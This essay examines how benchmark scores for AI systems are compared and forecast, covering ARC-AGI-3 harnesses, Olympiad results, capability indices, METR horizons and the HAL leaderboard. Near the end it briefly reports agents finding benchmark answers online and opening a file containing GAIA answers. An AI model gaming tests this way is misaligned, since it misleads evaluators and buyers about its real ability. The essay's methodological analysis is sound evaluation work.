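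Past evaluations show why readers need to know how much effort went into a test. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as prompting a model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought this was unlikely to have made it greatly underestimate what the models could do, and it began tracking such gaps. It also extended the time between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushing elicitation.

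AISI's protocol gives more practical guidance. Its researchers choose a baseline, run a pilot study, guard against leaked test data and look for obvious failures in the model's use of tools. They report both the elicitation methods that worked and those that didn't, though mainly to their colleagues. They also use elicitation to model attackers with different skills and computing budgets, since a method that needs a large team of experts is weak evidence of what a novice could do. AISI's public report on Mythos Preview gives the number of runs and the token limit for each model, so readers can see that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached its limit.

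## Capability forecasts built on mixed scores

Forecasters rarely see details such as run counts and token limits. They usually take the best score reported at each date and draw a line through the points. If some points come from specialist systems, or from models running in purpose-built software, the slope reflects both the rate of progress and the gap between kinds of system.

Suppose scores for one kind of system rise by *b* points a day, and a special harness or special training adds a bonus δ. A line through two scores, measured at times *t*₁ and *t*₂, has the slope

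$$b + \frac{\delta_2 - \delta_1}{t_2 - t_1}$$

The bonus cancels out if both scores include it. If only the later score does, the line is too steep. If only the earlier one does, the line is too flat and may even fall.

ARC Prize's list of results mixes scores from different harnesses in a single ARC-AGI-3 column. The column goes from 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026 to 99.95% for GPT-6 Astra on September 2, a rise of 1.74 points a day. Opus 5 used the Standard harness, while Astra's listed score comes from the Provider Adapter. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, so the like-for-like rise was 0.81 points a day, and the change of harness accounts for more than half of the listed rise.

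After September, the same column makes progress look too slow because it can hardly rise any further, while the best Standard score rose another 18.5 points by November 9. ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to label the harness for each result, but a forecaster who copies this column gets the numbers without the labels.

Even a single model can produce very different data points. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness, and the 12 scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%. That range is slightly wider than the rise in the best Standard score between March and November. With the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than at the low setting (17.5%).

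### Three dates for each threshold

Many forecasting questions ask when AI will first reach a certain score. For ARC-AGI-3, the answer depends on which scores count:

| Scores that count | First 50% | First 95% | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harness on the public games | March 13, 2026 | July 15, 2026 | 124 |
| Verified, Provider Adapter | September 2, 2026 | September 2, 2026 | 0 |
| Verified, Standard harness | September 2, 2026 | Not reached by early December | More than 90 |

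The dates for reaching 50% are up to 173 days apart. For 95%, the first two rules give dates 49 days apart. Faisal lists Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% as the best Standard score in early December, so the Standard date for 95% will be at least 143 days after the first public one.

The first row comes from ARC Prize's Community Leaderboard, so its scores are self-reported. The 50% date is for an agent that searches its game logs and scored 50.2%, and the 95% date is for Rodionov's agent, which scored 99.0%. The board also lists a 95.3% score from April 14, but that entry consists of human intelligence built into a harness. A program that looked for the first score above 95% would pick that entry and give a date three months too early.

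The March date is also doubtful, because it falls 12 days before ARC Prize launched the benchmark. It may still be right, since some researchers tested harnesses on the games before the launch. But a copy of the board from May 21, shared under the title *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, shows a 5.2% entry first among AI systems and marks the log-searching agent's score as pending. Someone forecasting that day would have thought public scores were still in single digits. Without the March entry, the first score above 50% is 63.1%, dated May 18. That entry wasn't on the May 21 copy either. Using the May 18 date would shorten the 173-day gap to 107 days.

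The second row shows zero mostly because ARC Prize had published no Provider Adapter scores before Astra's, so the first one crossed both thresholds at once. OpenAI's own run of GPT-5.6 Sol in July, with similar memory features, reached only 38.3% on the public games, but Opus 5 might have passed 50% with the Provider Adapter. Astra at medium effort had a Standard score only eight points higher than Opus 5's, and it gained 60 points from the adapter. If Opus 5 had gained even half as much, the 50% date would have been in July.

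Forecasters can also extend the Standard series to estimate when it will reach 95%. A straight line through Astra's 62.7% and Fable's 81.2% reaches 95% around December 30, 2026. Assuming that the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), rises steadily may be more realistic near the top of a scale, and gives a date of about February 24, 2027. Two points from different companies are too few to support either date, and neither calculation makes sense if one of the points comes from the Provider Adapter.

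The outcome of a forecast can also depend on who must build the system. The prediction that AI would solve ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 was right for commercial models with their own memory features, but no team has yet claimed ARC Prize's $700,000 grand prize for the benchmark, and the best contest entry scored 72.56%.

Before the launch, ARC Prize forecast that AI would need many more actions than people, even on games it could solve. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize accepts this as a sign that Astra has surpassed people on this measure. But its forecast hadn't specified a harness, and Astra might have looked much less efficient with the Standard one.

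In one such chart, Zeng and colleagues plot ARC-AGI-3 scores with filled markers for results that ARC Prize verified and hollow markers for self-reported results on the public games, so readers can see two trends instead of one. The markers don't distinguish between harnesses, but there were no verified Provider Adapter scores when the chart came out in July.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

Mixed scores can also produce a suspiciously regular trend. The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, has six problems worth seven points each. The best results that AI developers announced were 28 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. These scores lie on a straight line, with one more problem solved each year, but they come from very different systems and from problem sets of varying difficulty.

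The 28 points in 2024 came from two specialist systems from Google DeepMind. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handles geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof then invented variations of the problems and trained on them during the contest, a form of per-task training. It needed up to three days for one problem, whereas human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

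At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the human time limit. They were general language models, though Google had given its version extra training in mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems. A specialist system from the startup Harmonic also solved five problems that year, with proofs in Lean.

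Customers could not yet use any of these systems. When the research project MathArena gave the 2025 problems to publicly available models, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 13 points, too few for a bronze medal. A forecaster could therefore plot either 13 or 35 for Google's general models in the same month, depending on whether the forecast was about products or the best the company could do.

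In July 2026, AFP reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect Olympiad scores. These results show that AI can solve a whole Olympiad paper. To add the scores to a trend for general models, a forecaster would need to know what the systems were trained on and how much computing power they used.

In 2021, while debating how suddenly AI would improve, the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky forecast whether an AI would be able to win gold at one of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) contests from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They adopted time limits from the IMO Grand Challenge for AI but didn't say whether the AI had to be a general model.

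AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 missed gold at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by one point. One more point would have settled a forecast that set no limit on solving time, a year before any general model won gold. Under the agreed time limit, AlphaProof's three-day search wouldn't have counted. General models won gold within the limit in 2025, so the outcome favored Yudkowsky.

Those results did not meet the Grand Challenge's rules. Under these rules, the AI receives a formal version of each problem and must produce a proof that a computer can check, and developers must release their code before the contest. The rules suit a specialist like AlphaProof and exclude a closed language model that writes in English. Yudkowsky had anticipated this difficulty and said his forecast was about technical ability, not whether anyone would release the code.

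Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. The forecast defined this as problem 6 by default. It switched to problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule selected problem 3, which AlphaProof did not solve. In 2025 the rule selected problem 6, and neither of the two general models solved it. The rule prevented an argument about which problem was hardest, but it also meant that AlphaProof's impressive result in 2024 didn't count.

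### Two measures that combine many tests

Forecasters can avoid relying on one benchmark by using a measure that combines many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, does this with scores from Epoch's own tests and from other people's. It models a system's score on a benchmark as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

where *C* is the model's overall ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Epoch estimates all these numbers together. It can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models' results connect the tests.

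A model needs results on several benchmarks to get a rating, which keeps out most specialists. Without that requirement, HRM would get almost the same rating as Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the two tied on ARC-AGI-1 and HRM has few other scores to lower its rating.

The requirement doesn't solve the problem of several scores for one model. The equation has a single ability for each model and no term for the harness, so the rating depends on which score is used. If ARC-AGI-3 counted towards the index, Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9% would imply, on that benchmark alone, an ability 6.4/α higher than its Standard score of 62.7%. The difference between Opus 5 and Astra with the Standard harness is 1.4/α, so the choice of score for Astra would matter more than the difference between the two models.

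The effect on a model's overall rating would be much smaller, since its other scores also count. But labs add memory and tools to many of their tests at about the same time, so the errors are in the same direction and don't average out. An index could always use the highest score, or always the score from one fixed harness. Switching between these rules partway through distorts the trend in the same way as the ARC-AGI-3 column.

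METR, the nonprofit that reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, limits this problem by running its own tests. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. METR gives each agent a large set of software and research tasks and fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

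Here *h* is the horizon and β is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

METR tests general language models in agent software that it supplies, so its series excludes narrow specialists and companies' best self-reported runs. METR runs each agent several times per task and counts both failures and successes, which prevents the kind of inflation that came from rerunning Schema's worst games.

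The horizon still measures a model and its software together. METR has not used identical software for every model. For example, it adapted its setup for OpenAI's o1 models, which struggled with the usual one. METR estimated in 2025 that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. On that trend, software that doubles a model's horizon brings a forecast date forward by about seven months, and software that lengthens it by 50% brings the date forward by about four.

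METR later compared its standard harness with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and found no clear advantage for either product. Harness choice therefore seems to matter much less for these tasks than for ARC-AGI-3, at least among well-built harnesses. METR's harness lets a model keep its history and run code, unlike ARC Prize's Standard harness.

### Specialists as early warnings

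Forecasters lose useful evidence if they separate specialist systems from general ones and then ignore the specialists. AlphaProof reached silver-medal level a year before general models won gold. Anyone who dismissed it because it needed formal problems and three days would have missed a good sign of what was coming. A specialist's success proves that current methods can do the task, and other developers can copy some of those methods. On ARC-AGI-3, harnesses with self-reported scores passed 95% on the public games seven weeks before a verified model did so with its provider's own memory features.

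The delay between a specialist system reaching a level and a general model matching it varies widely. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and a quarter of a century later the first versions of ChatGPT still made illegal moves. Sometimes the general model comes first. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 on July 9, 2026, almost five months before the contest results in which the best entry scored 91.25%. A specialist's result is therefore better evidence that general models will eventually reach the same level than it is of when they will.

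In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a forecasting method. They fine-tune small models to specialize in a task, then use these specialists to predict when larger models will manage the task without fine-tuning. The method is meant for abilities that have not yet emerged, when an ordinary trend line is still flat.

As Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found, fine-tuned models start to beat guessing at a smaller scale than untuned ones. Snell and colleagues add that the size of the shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. They model the score as

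$$\text{score} = A \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

where *L* is the model's pre-training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. *E* is the loss at which the model starts to improve on guessing, *B* is the score from guessing, and *A* is how fast the score rises after that. With *D* fine-tuning examples, the starting point is

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{a} + C$$

The team fine-tunes small models on different amounts of data and estimates *k*, *a* and *C* from the results. It then reduces *D* to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt. The resulting *E* is the prediction for a model that has not been fine-tuned.

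For the main test, they used checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, saved at different stages of its training. Versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters had already passed the starting point on all four benchmarks, so the team could check its predictions against them. All four fell within 0.1 nats, the unit in which it measured loss. The team then left out the more capable checkpoints to find out how early the method would have worked:

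| Benchmark | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the method would give about a year's notice for MMLU and five months for CommonsenseQA. That notice would help a company plan safety tests, but OpenAI has predicted performance over a much larger range, a thousandfold increase in compute, for tasks on which models had already begun to improve.

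The results may also make the method look somewhat better than it is. Snell and colleagues knew where the larger models had started to improve, and they compared different forms of the equation on the same four benchmarks. On GSM8K, one prediction narrowly failed even though another, made with less capable checkpoints, succeeded. They attribute this to noise, which is plausible, but a forecaster who had only the failed prediction could not have known that.

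They made one real forecast, for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. After fine-tuning all three Llama 2 models on different amounts of data, they predicted that untuned models would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion.

Nobody has tested that forecast, because Meta never released a larger model trained on the Llama 2 data. The 405-billion-parameter model it released in 2024 is inside the predicted range, but it belongs to the Llama 3 family and was trained on far more text, including much more code. Its success on APPS would not confirm the forecast, because the extra code might have made the ability appear at a smaller model size.

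Snell and colleagues also expect that fine-tuning may help less when a model has to combine many skills, as agents do. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that training gpt-oss specifically on cybersecurity puzzles barely improved its performance on harder attacks. If a small model fails at a task that combines many skills, even after fine-tuning, that is weak evidence that larger models will fail too.

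## How the cases compare, and how to report and normalize scores

Forecasters, buyers and risk assessors need to know what went into a score. The table lists the main factors for 13 of the systems discussed so far. "Internal" means the sampling happens inside the company's own system.

| System and test | Training before the test | Per-task training | Samples | Harness | Split | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
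| HRM, ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-style puzzles only | Yes | Vote over 1,000 altered copies | Its own pipeline | Semi-private | $1.48 a task, training included |
| TRM, ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-style puzzles only | Yes | Vote over 1,000 altered copies | Its own pipeline | Public | $1.76 a task in ARC Prize's test |
| o3 preview, ARC-AGI-1 | Broad, plus 300 ARC tasks | No | 6 or 1,024 | ARC Prize's bare harness | Semi-private | About $27 or $4,560 a task |
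| NVARC, ARC-AGI-2 | General model retrained on puzzles | Yes | Search over 16 versions of each input | Its own pipeline | Private | $0.20 a task (budget allowance) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ARC-AGI-2 | Broad, undisclosed | No | Internal | ARC Prize's bare harness | Semi-private | $2.20 a task |
| Poetiq on Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | Broad, undisclosed | No | Several runs, with program checks | Built for ARC | Semi-private | $30.57 a task |
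| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Broad, undisclosed | No | Internal | Standard or Provider Adapter | Semi-private | $26,100 or $18,800 a run |
| Med-PaLM 2, MedQA | General model tuned on exam questions | No | Vote over 33 revised answers | Fixed examples in the prompt | Test questions | 44 calls a question |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt, MedQA | Broad, undisclosed | No | Vote over 5 answers | Similar examples in the prompt | Test questions | 5 calls a question |
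| RealMLP, TabArena | None | Yes, on each dataset | Default, or an average over tuned settings | TabArena's pipeline | 51 datasets | 22 or 6,565 seconds per 1,000 rows |
| gpt-oss, biology version | General model trained for misuse | No | Voting didn't help | Web browsing | Several biology tests | Assumed seven-figure budget |
| AlphaProof, 2024 Olympiad | Formal mathematics | Yes | Search with a proof checker | Problems translated by hand | Contest problems | Up to three days a problem |
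| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 Olympiad | Broad, plus extra mathematics | No | Internal | Ordinary language | Contest problems | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |

In several of these cases, matching one factor shrank or removed the gap between two systems. HRM's advantage over an ordinary transformer mostly disappeared when both ran in the same pipeline, and Med-PaLM 2 tied with GPT-4 when neither used voting. The o3 preview's lead over TRM is an exception, since matching the sample counts hardly changes it.

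The uneven conditions don't always favour the specialist. HRM had training and votes that the language models on its chart lacked, but Astra was a generalist held back by a harness that discarded its reasoning. OpenAI deliberately gave gpt-oss better conditions than its open rivals. Most models on TabArena are normally trained on each dataset, so this training gives RealMLP no special advantage.

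Whether two scores are comparable also depends on the question:

| Pair of scores | Comparable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HRM and a same-size transformer in its pipeline | Directly | Same data, altered copies and vote, though HRM used more computation |
| Astra with each harness at max effort | Directly | Only the harness differs |
| RealMLP and CatBoost, both default | Directly | Same datasets, no tuning |
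| HRM and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both semi-private | Directly as solvers of these puzzles, not as learners | Same puzzles and attempts, different training |
| Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 | After adjustment | Prompts and numbers of calls need matching |
| TRM and the o3 preview, both public | After adjustment | Samples and attempts need matching |
| NVARC and Claude Opus 4.5 | After adjustment | The sets are equally hard, but the costs cover different things |
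| HRM (public) and o3-mini-high (semi-private) | Not at all | The two sets may differ in difficulty |
| Astra (Provider Adapter) and GPT-5.6 Sol (Standard) | Not at all | Model and harness both differ |
| Tuned gpt-oss and untuned Kimi K2 | Not at all, as a ranking | Only gpt-oss had special training and browsing |
| AlphaProof in 2024 and Deep Think in 2025 | Not at all | Different problems and time limits |

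Some of the pairs marked "not at all" can be compared using a different score. HRM's semi-private result can be compared with o3-mini-high's, and Astra's Standard result with Sol's.

### Equal budgets

The simplest adjustment is to give every system the same budget, as ARC Prize does in its contest, but the resulting ranking holds only for that budget.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, tried 50 random settings for each of two text classifiers. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had higher expected accuracy than a neural network if a researcher tried fewer than about ten settings, but lower if they tried more. Logistic regression took 1.56 seconds to train and the network took 39, on different hardware, so logistic regression would stay ahead over a wider range of budgets if they were measured in training time instead of number of settings.

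Dodge and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the expected best validation score for each number of settings *n*:

$$\sum_v v \left[\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\right]$$

Here $\hat{P}(V \le v)$ is the share of all trials that scored *v* or less. Researchers can calculate the whole curve from trials they have already run.

Suppose system A scores 73, 74, 74, 74 and 75 with five random settings, and system B scores 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. B has the best result, but A is better on average. The formula gives the first two columns of scores:

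| Settings tried | A | B | A, unbiased | B, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 74.6 | 77.5 |
| 5 | 74.7 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 80.0 |

The unbiased columns use a correction from *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020). The original formula can draw the same trial twice, so on average it underestimates the best score. The corrected formula averages the best score over all sets of *n* different trials. For *n* = 2, B's five scores form ten pairs. The 80 is the higher score in four of them, the 75 in three, the 70 in two and the 65 in one, which gives an average of 75.0. With two settings, the original formula puts A first and the corrected one puts B first. Tang and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulations based on two real text classifiers.

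Both versions assume that researchers choose settings at random, which people tuning by hand don't do. Neither can estimate scores for more trials than were run. Running the same number of trials for each system also doesn't remove differences in prior knowledge, since years of experience with a popular model may have narrowed the range of settings worth trying. Dodge and colleagues concede that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair.

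If the system with the smaller budget wins, a larger budget can't explain the win. GPT-4 with Medprompt used five calls per question and beat Med-PaLM 2, which used 44, so the number of calls doesn't explain its lead. This rule is less reliable for voting than for tuning, because extra votes can lower a score.

### Accuracy against cost

Plotting accuracy against cost avoids having to choose one budget. The best entries form a frontier, on which no system is both cheaper and more accurate than another. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) includes such a plot for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. None of the published agents in the plot that used elaborate planning and debugging was significantly more accurate than a simple baseline, which called GPT-4 repeatedly, with slightly more randomness each time, until its program passed the example tests. One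 of these agents cost more than 50 times as much as the baseline.

A fair plot needs to separate one-time costs from running costs. If preparing a system costs *F* and each task then costs *v*, the average cost over *N* tasks is

$$\frac{F}{N} + v$$

Kapoor and colleagues spent extra effort searching for shorter prompts for a question-answering system based on GPT-3.5. The shorter prompts cut its running cost by 53% with similar accuracy, making it cheaper overall than the standard version after 1,350 tasks. HRM doesn't fit the formula as well because it has to train again for each new batch of puzzles.

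Giving a system all its tasks at once can also distort its measured cost. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, gives a model the whole book and all the questions together. A retrieval system, which looks up relevant passages instead, costs half as much on this test. But readers usually ask one question at a time, so a model that reads the whole book must process it again for each question. Kapoor and colleagues found that retrieval was then over 20 times cheaper, at roughly equal accuracy. HRM's cost of $1.48 has a similar weakness.

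Prices change too. Publishing token counts alongside dollar costs lets readers recalculate them, but doesn't help with a system like HRM that isn't priced by the token. Parameter counts are a poor substitute for cost. Kapoor and colleagues point out that Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B cost twice as much as Meta's Llama 2 13B on one service, though Mistral's chart of active parameters made them look about equally expensive.

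### Separate tracks

Separate tracks avoid the need to convert scores between unlike systems. ARC Prize separates contest entries, verified commercial models and community submissions, but these tracks don't cleanly divide specialists from generalists. Community submissions are required to be "general purpose", yet harnesses built specifically for ARC appear on that board. The contest also mixes specialists with general models.

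More detailed labels help with some of this. Snorkel AI, a data company, lists the model, harness, harness version, reasoning effort and cost in each row of a coding leaderboard. Under the strictest scoring, GPT-6 Astra solved 16.33% of the checkpoints at extra-high effort, for $3.87 per checkpoint, and 14.80% at medium effort, for $1.33. The version column shows that the two runs used different releases of OpenAI's Codex harness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of effort. The gap is also only three checkpoints out of 196.

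### Removing one ingredient at a time

Ablations, like ARC Prize's tests of HRM, give each ingredient a number:

$$\text{contribution of } i = \text{score with everything} - \text{score without } i$$

Removing one component at a time is the best way to find out why a system works, but the components' contributions don't have to add up to the total score. In Roye-Azar and colleagues' tests, TRM lost 10.75 of its 40 points without the vote and all 40 without the correct puzzle identifiers. These losses add up to 50.75 points, more than the total score, because the vote adds nothing without the identifiers.

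Averaging over both orders of removal makes the contributions add up to the full score. If TRM also scores zero with neither ingredient, which seems safe to assume, the vote adds 10.75 points with the identifiers and nothing without them, for an average of 5.4. The identifiers are credited with the other 34.6. But half the weight in the vote's average comes from a version of TRM without identifiers, which nobody would use, and six ingredients would take 64 test runs instead of seven.

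Some ingredients can't be removed independently. ARC Prize could have HRM vote on fewer altered copies than it trained on, but not more, because HRM can process only the kinds of alteration it has trained on. Outsiders also can't remove anything from a closed model. Giving both systems the same fine-tuning partly solves this, but only where the model's company allows it.

### How new should the test be?

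None of these adjustments helps if the test doesn't match the claim. Kapoor and colleagues propose that the more general a system is meant to be, the more the held-out data should differ from what its developers could see. They sorted 17 agent benchmarks by the generality they seemed to aim for:

| Intended generality | What to hold out | Benchmarks that do so or plan to |
|---|---|---|
| One task with fixed conditions | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
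| One task whose conditions may change | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in a domain | New tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Any domain | New domains | 0 of 2 |

The main example is STeP, an agent that led the WebArena benchmark for web browsing with a score of 35.8%. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks. For example, to find a user's profile on a copy of Reddit, the agent added a standard ending to the site's web address. This is reasonable for a system with a known list of jobs, but the agent could fail if the site changed its addresses, and the procedures wouldn't help on an unfamiliar site.

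By this standard, hidden ARC puzzles are a suitable test for HRM or NVARC, whose purpose is to solve ARC puzzles. They are weaker evidence that a commercial model can reason about anything new, because the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones. ARC-AGI-3's hidden games come closer to testing that ability.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models in domain-specific setups and as general agents. Most scored 10% to 30% lower as general agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 7% lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than 60% lower on reasoning tasks. Because the drops vary this much, a ranking from the domain-specific tests would be a poor guide to which model works best as a general agent.

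Kapoor and colleagues' scheme is harder to apply than it looks in the table. They often had to guess which level a benchmark's creators intended, and people can disagree about when a variation becomes a new task. When a model has been trained on much of the internet, nobody outside the company that trained it can be sure a domain is new to the model.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The same Princeton group put many of these ideas into practice. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) describe HAL, a leaderboard that runs agents through shared testing software and records their costs and full logs. Their first study covered nine models and nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. Earlier researchers had tested four or more of these models with a common harness on only two of the benchmarks.

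Specialist harnesses usually beat a general one. With the same models, the specialist harness won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, and 11 of 12 on a set of software repair tasks. The general harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. This evidence covers two benchmarks, though Kapoor and colleagues describe it as covering three. They had discarded the specialist harness for the third after finding test examples in its prompt.

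Higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, and the most expensive model tested was on the cost frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. The logs also contained eight cases in which agents found a benchmark's answers online.

A shared harness makes models easier to compare only if it suits them about equally well. HAL's own results on CORE-Bench cast doubt on that, because changing the harness reversed the ranking of two models. With HAL's specialist harness, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%, below the older Opus 4.1's 51%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post from the HAL team, reports that Opus 4.5 reached 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code, while Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower with Claude Code than with HAL's harness.

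Extra spending doesn't explain the jump, since Opus 4.5's run cost $168.99 with HAL's harness (Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*) and $87.16 with Claude Code (Princeton University's *Claude Code*). The team suspects that Anthropic tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that HAL's detailed instructions had begun to hinder stronger models. Correcting the grading then raised the score from 78% to 95%. Many of the grading errors had gone unnoticed while agents were too weak to reach the affected answers.

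Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) has since paused adding new models to study reliability. The university's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* measures whether repeated runs of a task agree, using $(2p-1)^2$, where *p* is the success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time scores zero, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. While preparing this work, the team found that HAL's general harness let agents open a file containing the answers to GAIA, a test of web research. HAL's three best GAIA entries use that harness, so their scores may be too high. Shared software removes many differences between tests, but a fault in it can affect every model tested with it.

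### A short reporting form

The form below combines these lessons and is not a published standard. It is short enough to accompany a leaderboard entry, and here it describes NVARC and Claude Opus 4.5 on ARC-AGI-2.

| Item | NVARC (specialist) | Claude Opus 4.5 (generalist) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | Solves new ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Solves new ARC-AGI-2 puzzles |
| Score, with standard error | 24.0% ± 3.9 points, two attempts | 37.6% ± 4.4 points, two attempts |
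| Test tasks | 120 private | 120 semi-private, matched for difficulty |
| Training before the test | Qwen3, then 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles | Undisclosed, may include ARC material |
| Per-task training | Yes, on 128 altered copies of each task | None |
| Samples and selection | Search over 16 versions, ranking over eight more | Internal to Anthropic's service |
| Harness and limits | Its own software, offline, 12 hours on four L4 processors | ARC Prize's bare harness, 64,000-token thinking setting |
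| Choice of result | Contestants could use semi-private scores to choose entries | One run |
| One-time cost | Puzzle generation and fine-tuning, not in the contest figure | Undisclosed |
| Cost per task | $0.20, a budget allowance | $2.20 at retail prices |
| Score with the main extras removed | 10.4%, against 29.0% with them (released version, semi-private) | No outside extras to remove |

The standard errors are approximate because the contest gives partial credit, but the form still supports the conclusion that Opus 4.5 solved more puzzles under these conditions. It doesn't show which system learns more from the same experience, because the training rows can't be matched. The last row shows that NVARC depends heavily on per-task training and search, which a reader couldn't tell from the 24% score alone.

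Whoever runs the test could fill in most of the form from existing records, but researchers often don't publish those records. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported how many settings the researchers had tried. Some developers will also have commercial reasons to leave boxes empty. Writing "undisclosed" is still more useful than leaving out the row, because readers can see which adjustments they can't make.

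### Can anyone equalize a lifetime of training?

No adjustment can equalize a 27-million-parameter network trained on puzzles and a model trained on much of the internet, so a critic could say that all this is beside the point. Dividing the generalist's training cost among its uses doesn't help, because nobody knows how many uses there will be or how much of the training was relevant to the puzzles.

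Dodge and colleagues' rule for unequal budgets rarely helps here either. HRM tied with Gemini after far less training, but it used a thousand votes, so its budget wasn't smaller in every respect. Still, HRM's score shows that a system can reach about 32% on these puzzles without internet-scale training, which is interesting in itself.

But equal lifetimes matter only when asking which method learns better, and researchers can answer that by comparing systems with the same starting point. Buyers and attackers both benefit from the generalist's training.

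### Do users need more than score and price?

Most users don't care how a system got its score, and Kapoor and colleagues largely agree. They separate research comparisons, where dollar prices hinder the comparison, from buying decisions, where the price is what matters. A buyer can skip the training rows of the form if the test closely resembles the job.

Buyers who care only about score and price often still need the rows on test tasks, harness and cost to know what score and price they would get. A company choosing a web agent by its WebArena score could have bought STeP, whose fixed procedures were written for someone else's websites. A developer using NovelQA to choose between a long-context model and retrieval would have underestimated retrieval's savings tenfold. A buyer who looked up Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench in the week before the Claude Code result would have seen a score of 42%, at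 almost twice the price of the Claude Code version, which scored 78%.

Equal scores can also hide very different mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that used the wrong credit card to book flights. A benchmark that gives zero for any failure scores such an agent the same as one that stops and admits it can't finish, but a customer would much prefer the one that stops.
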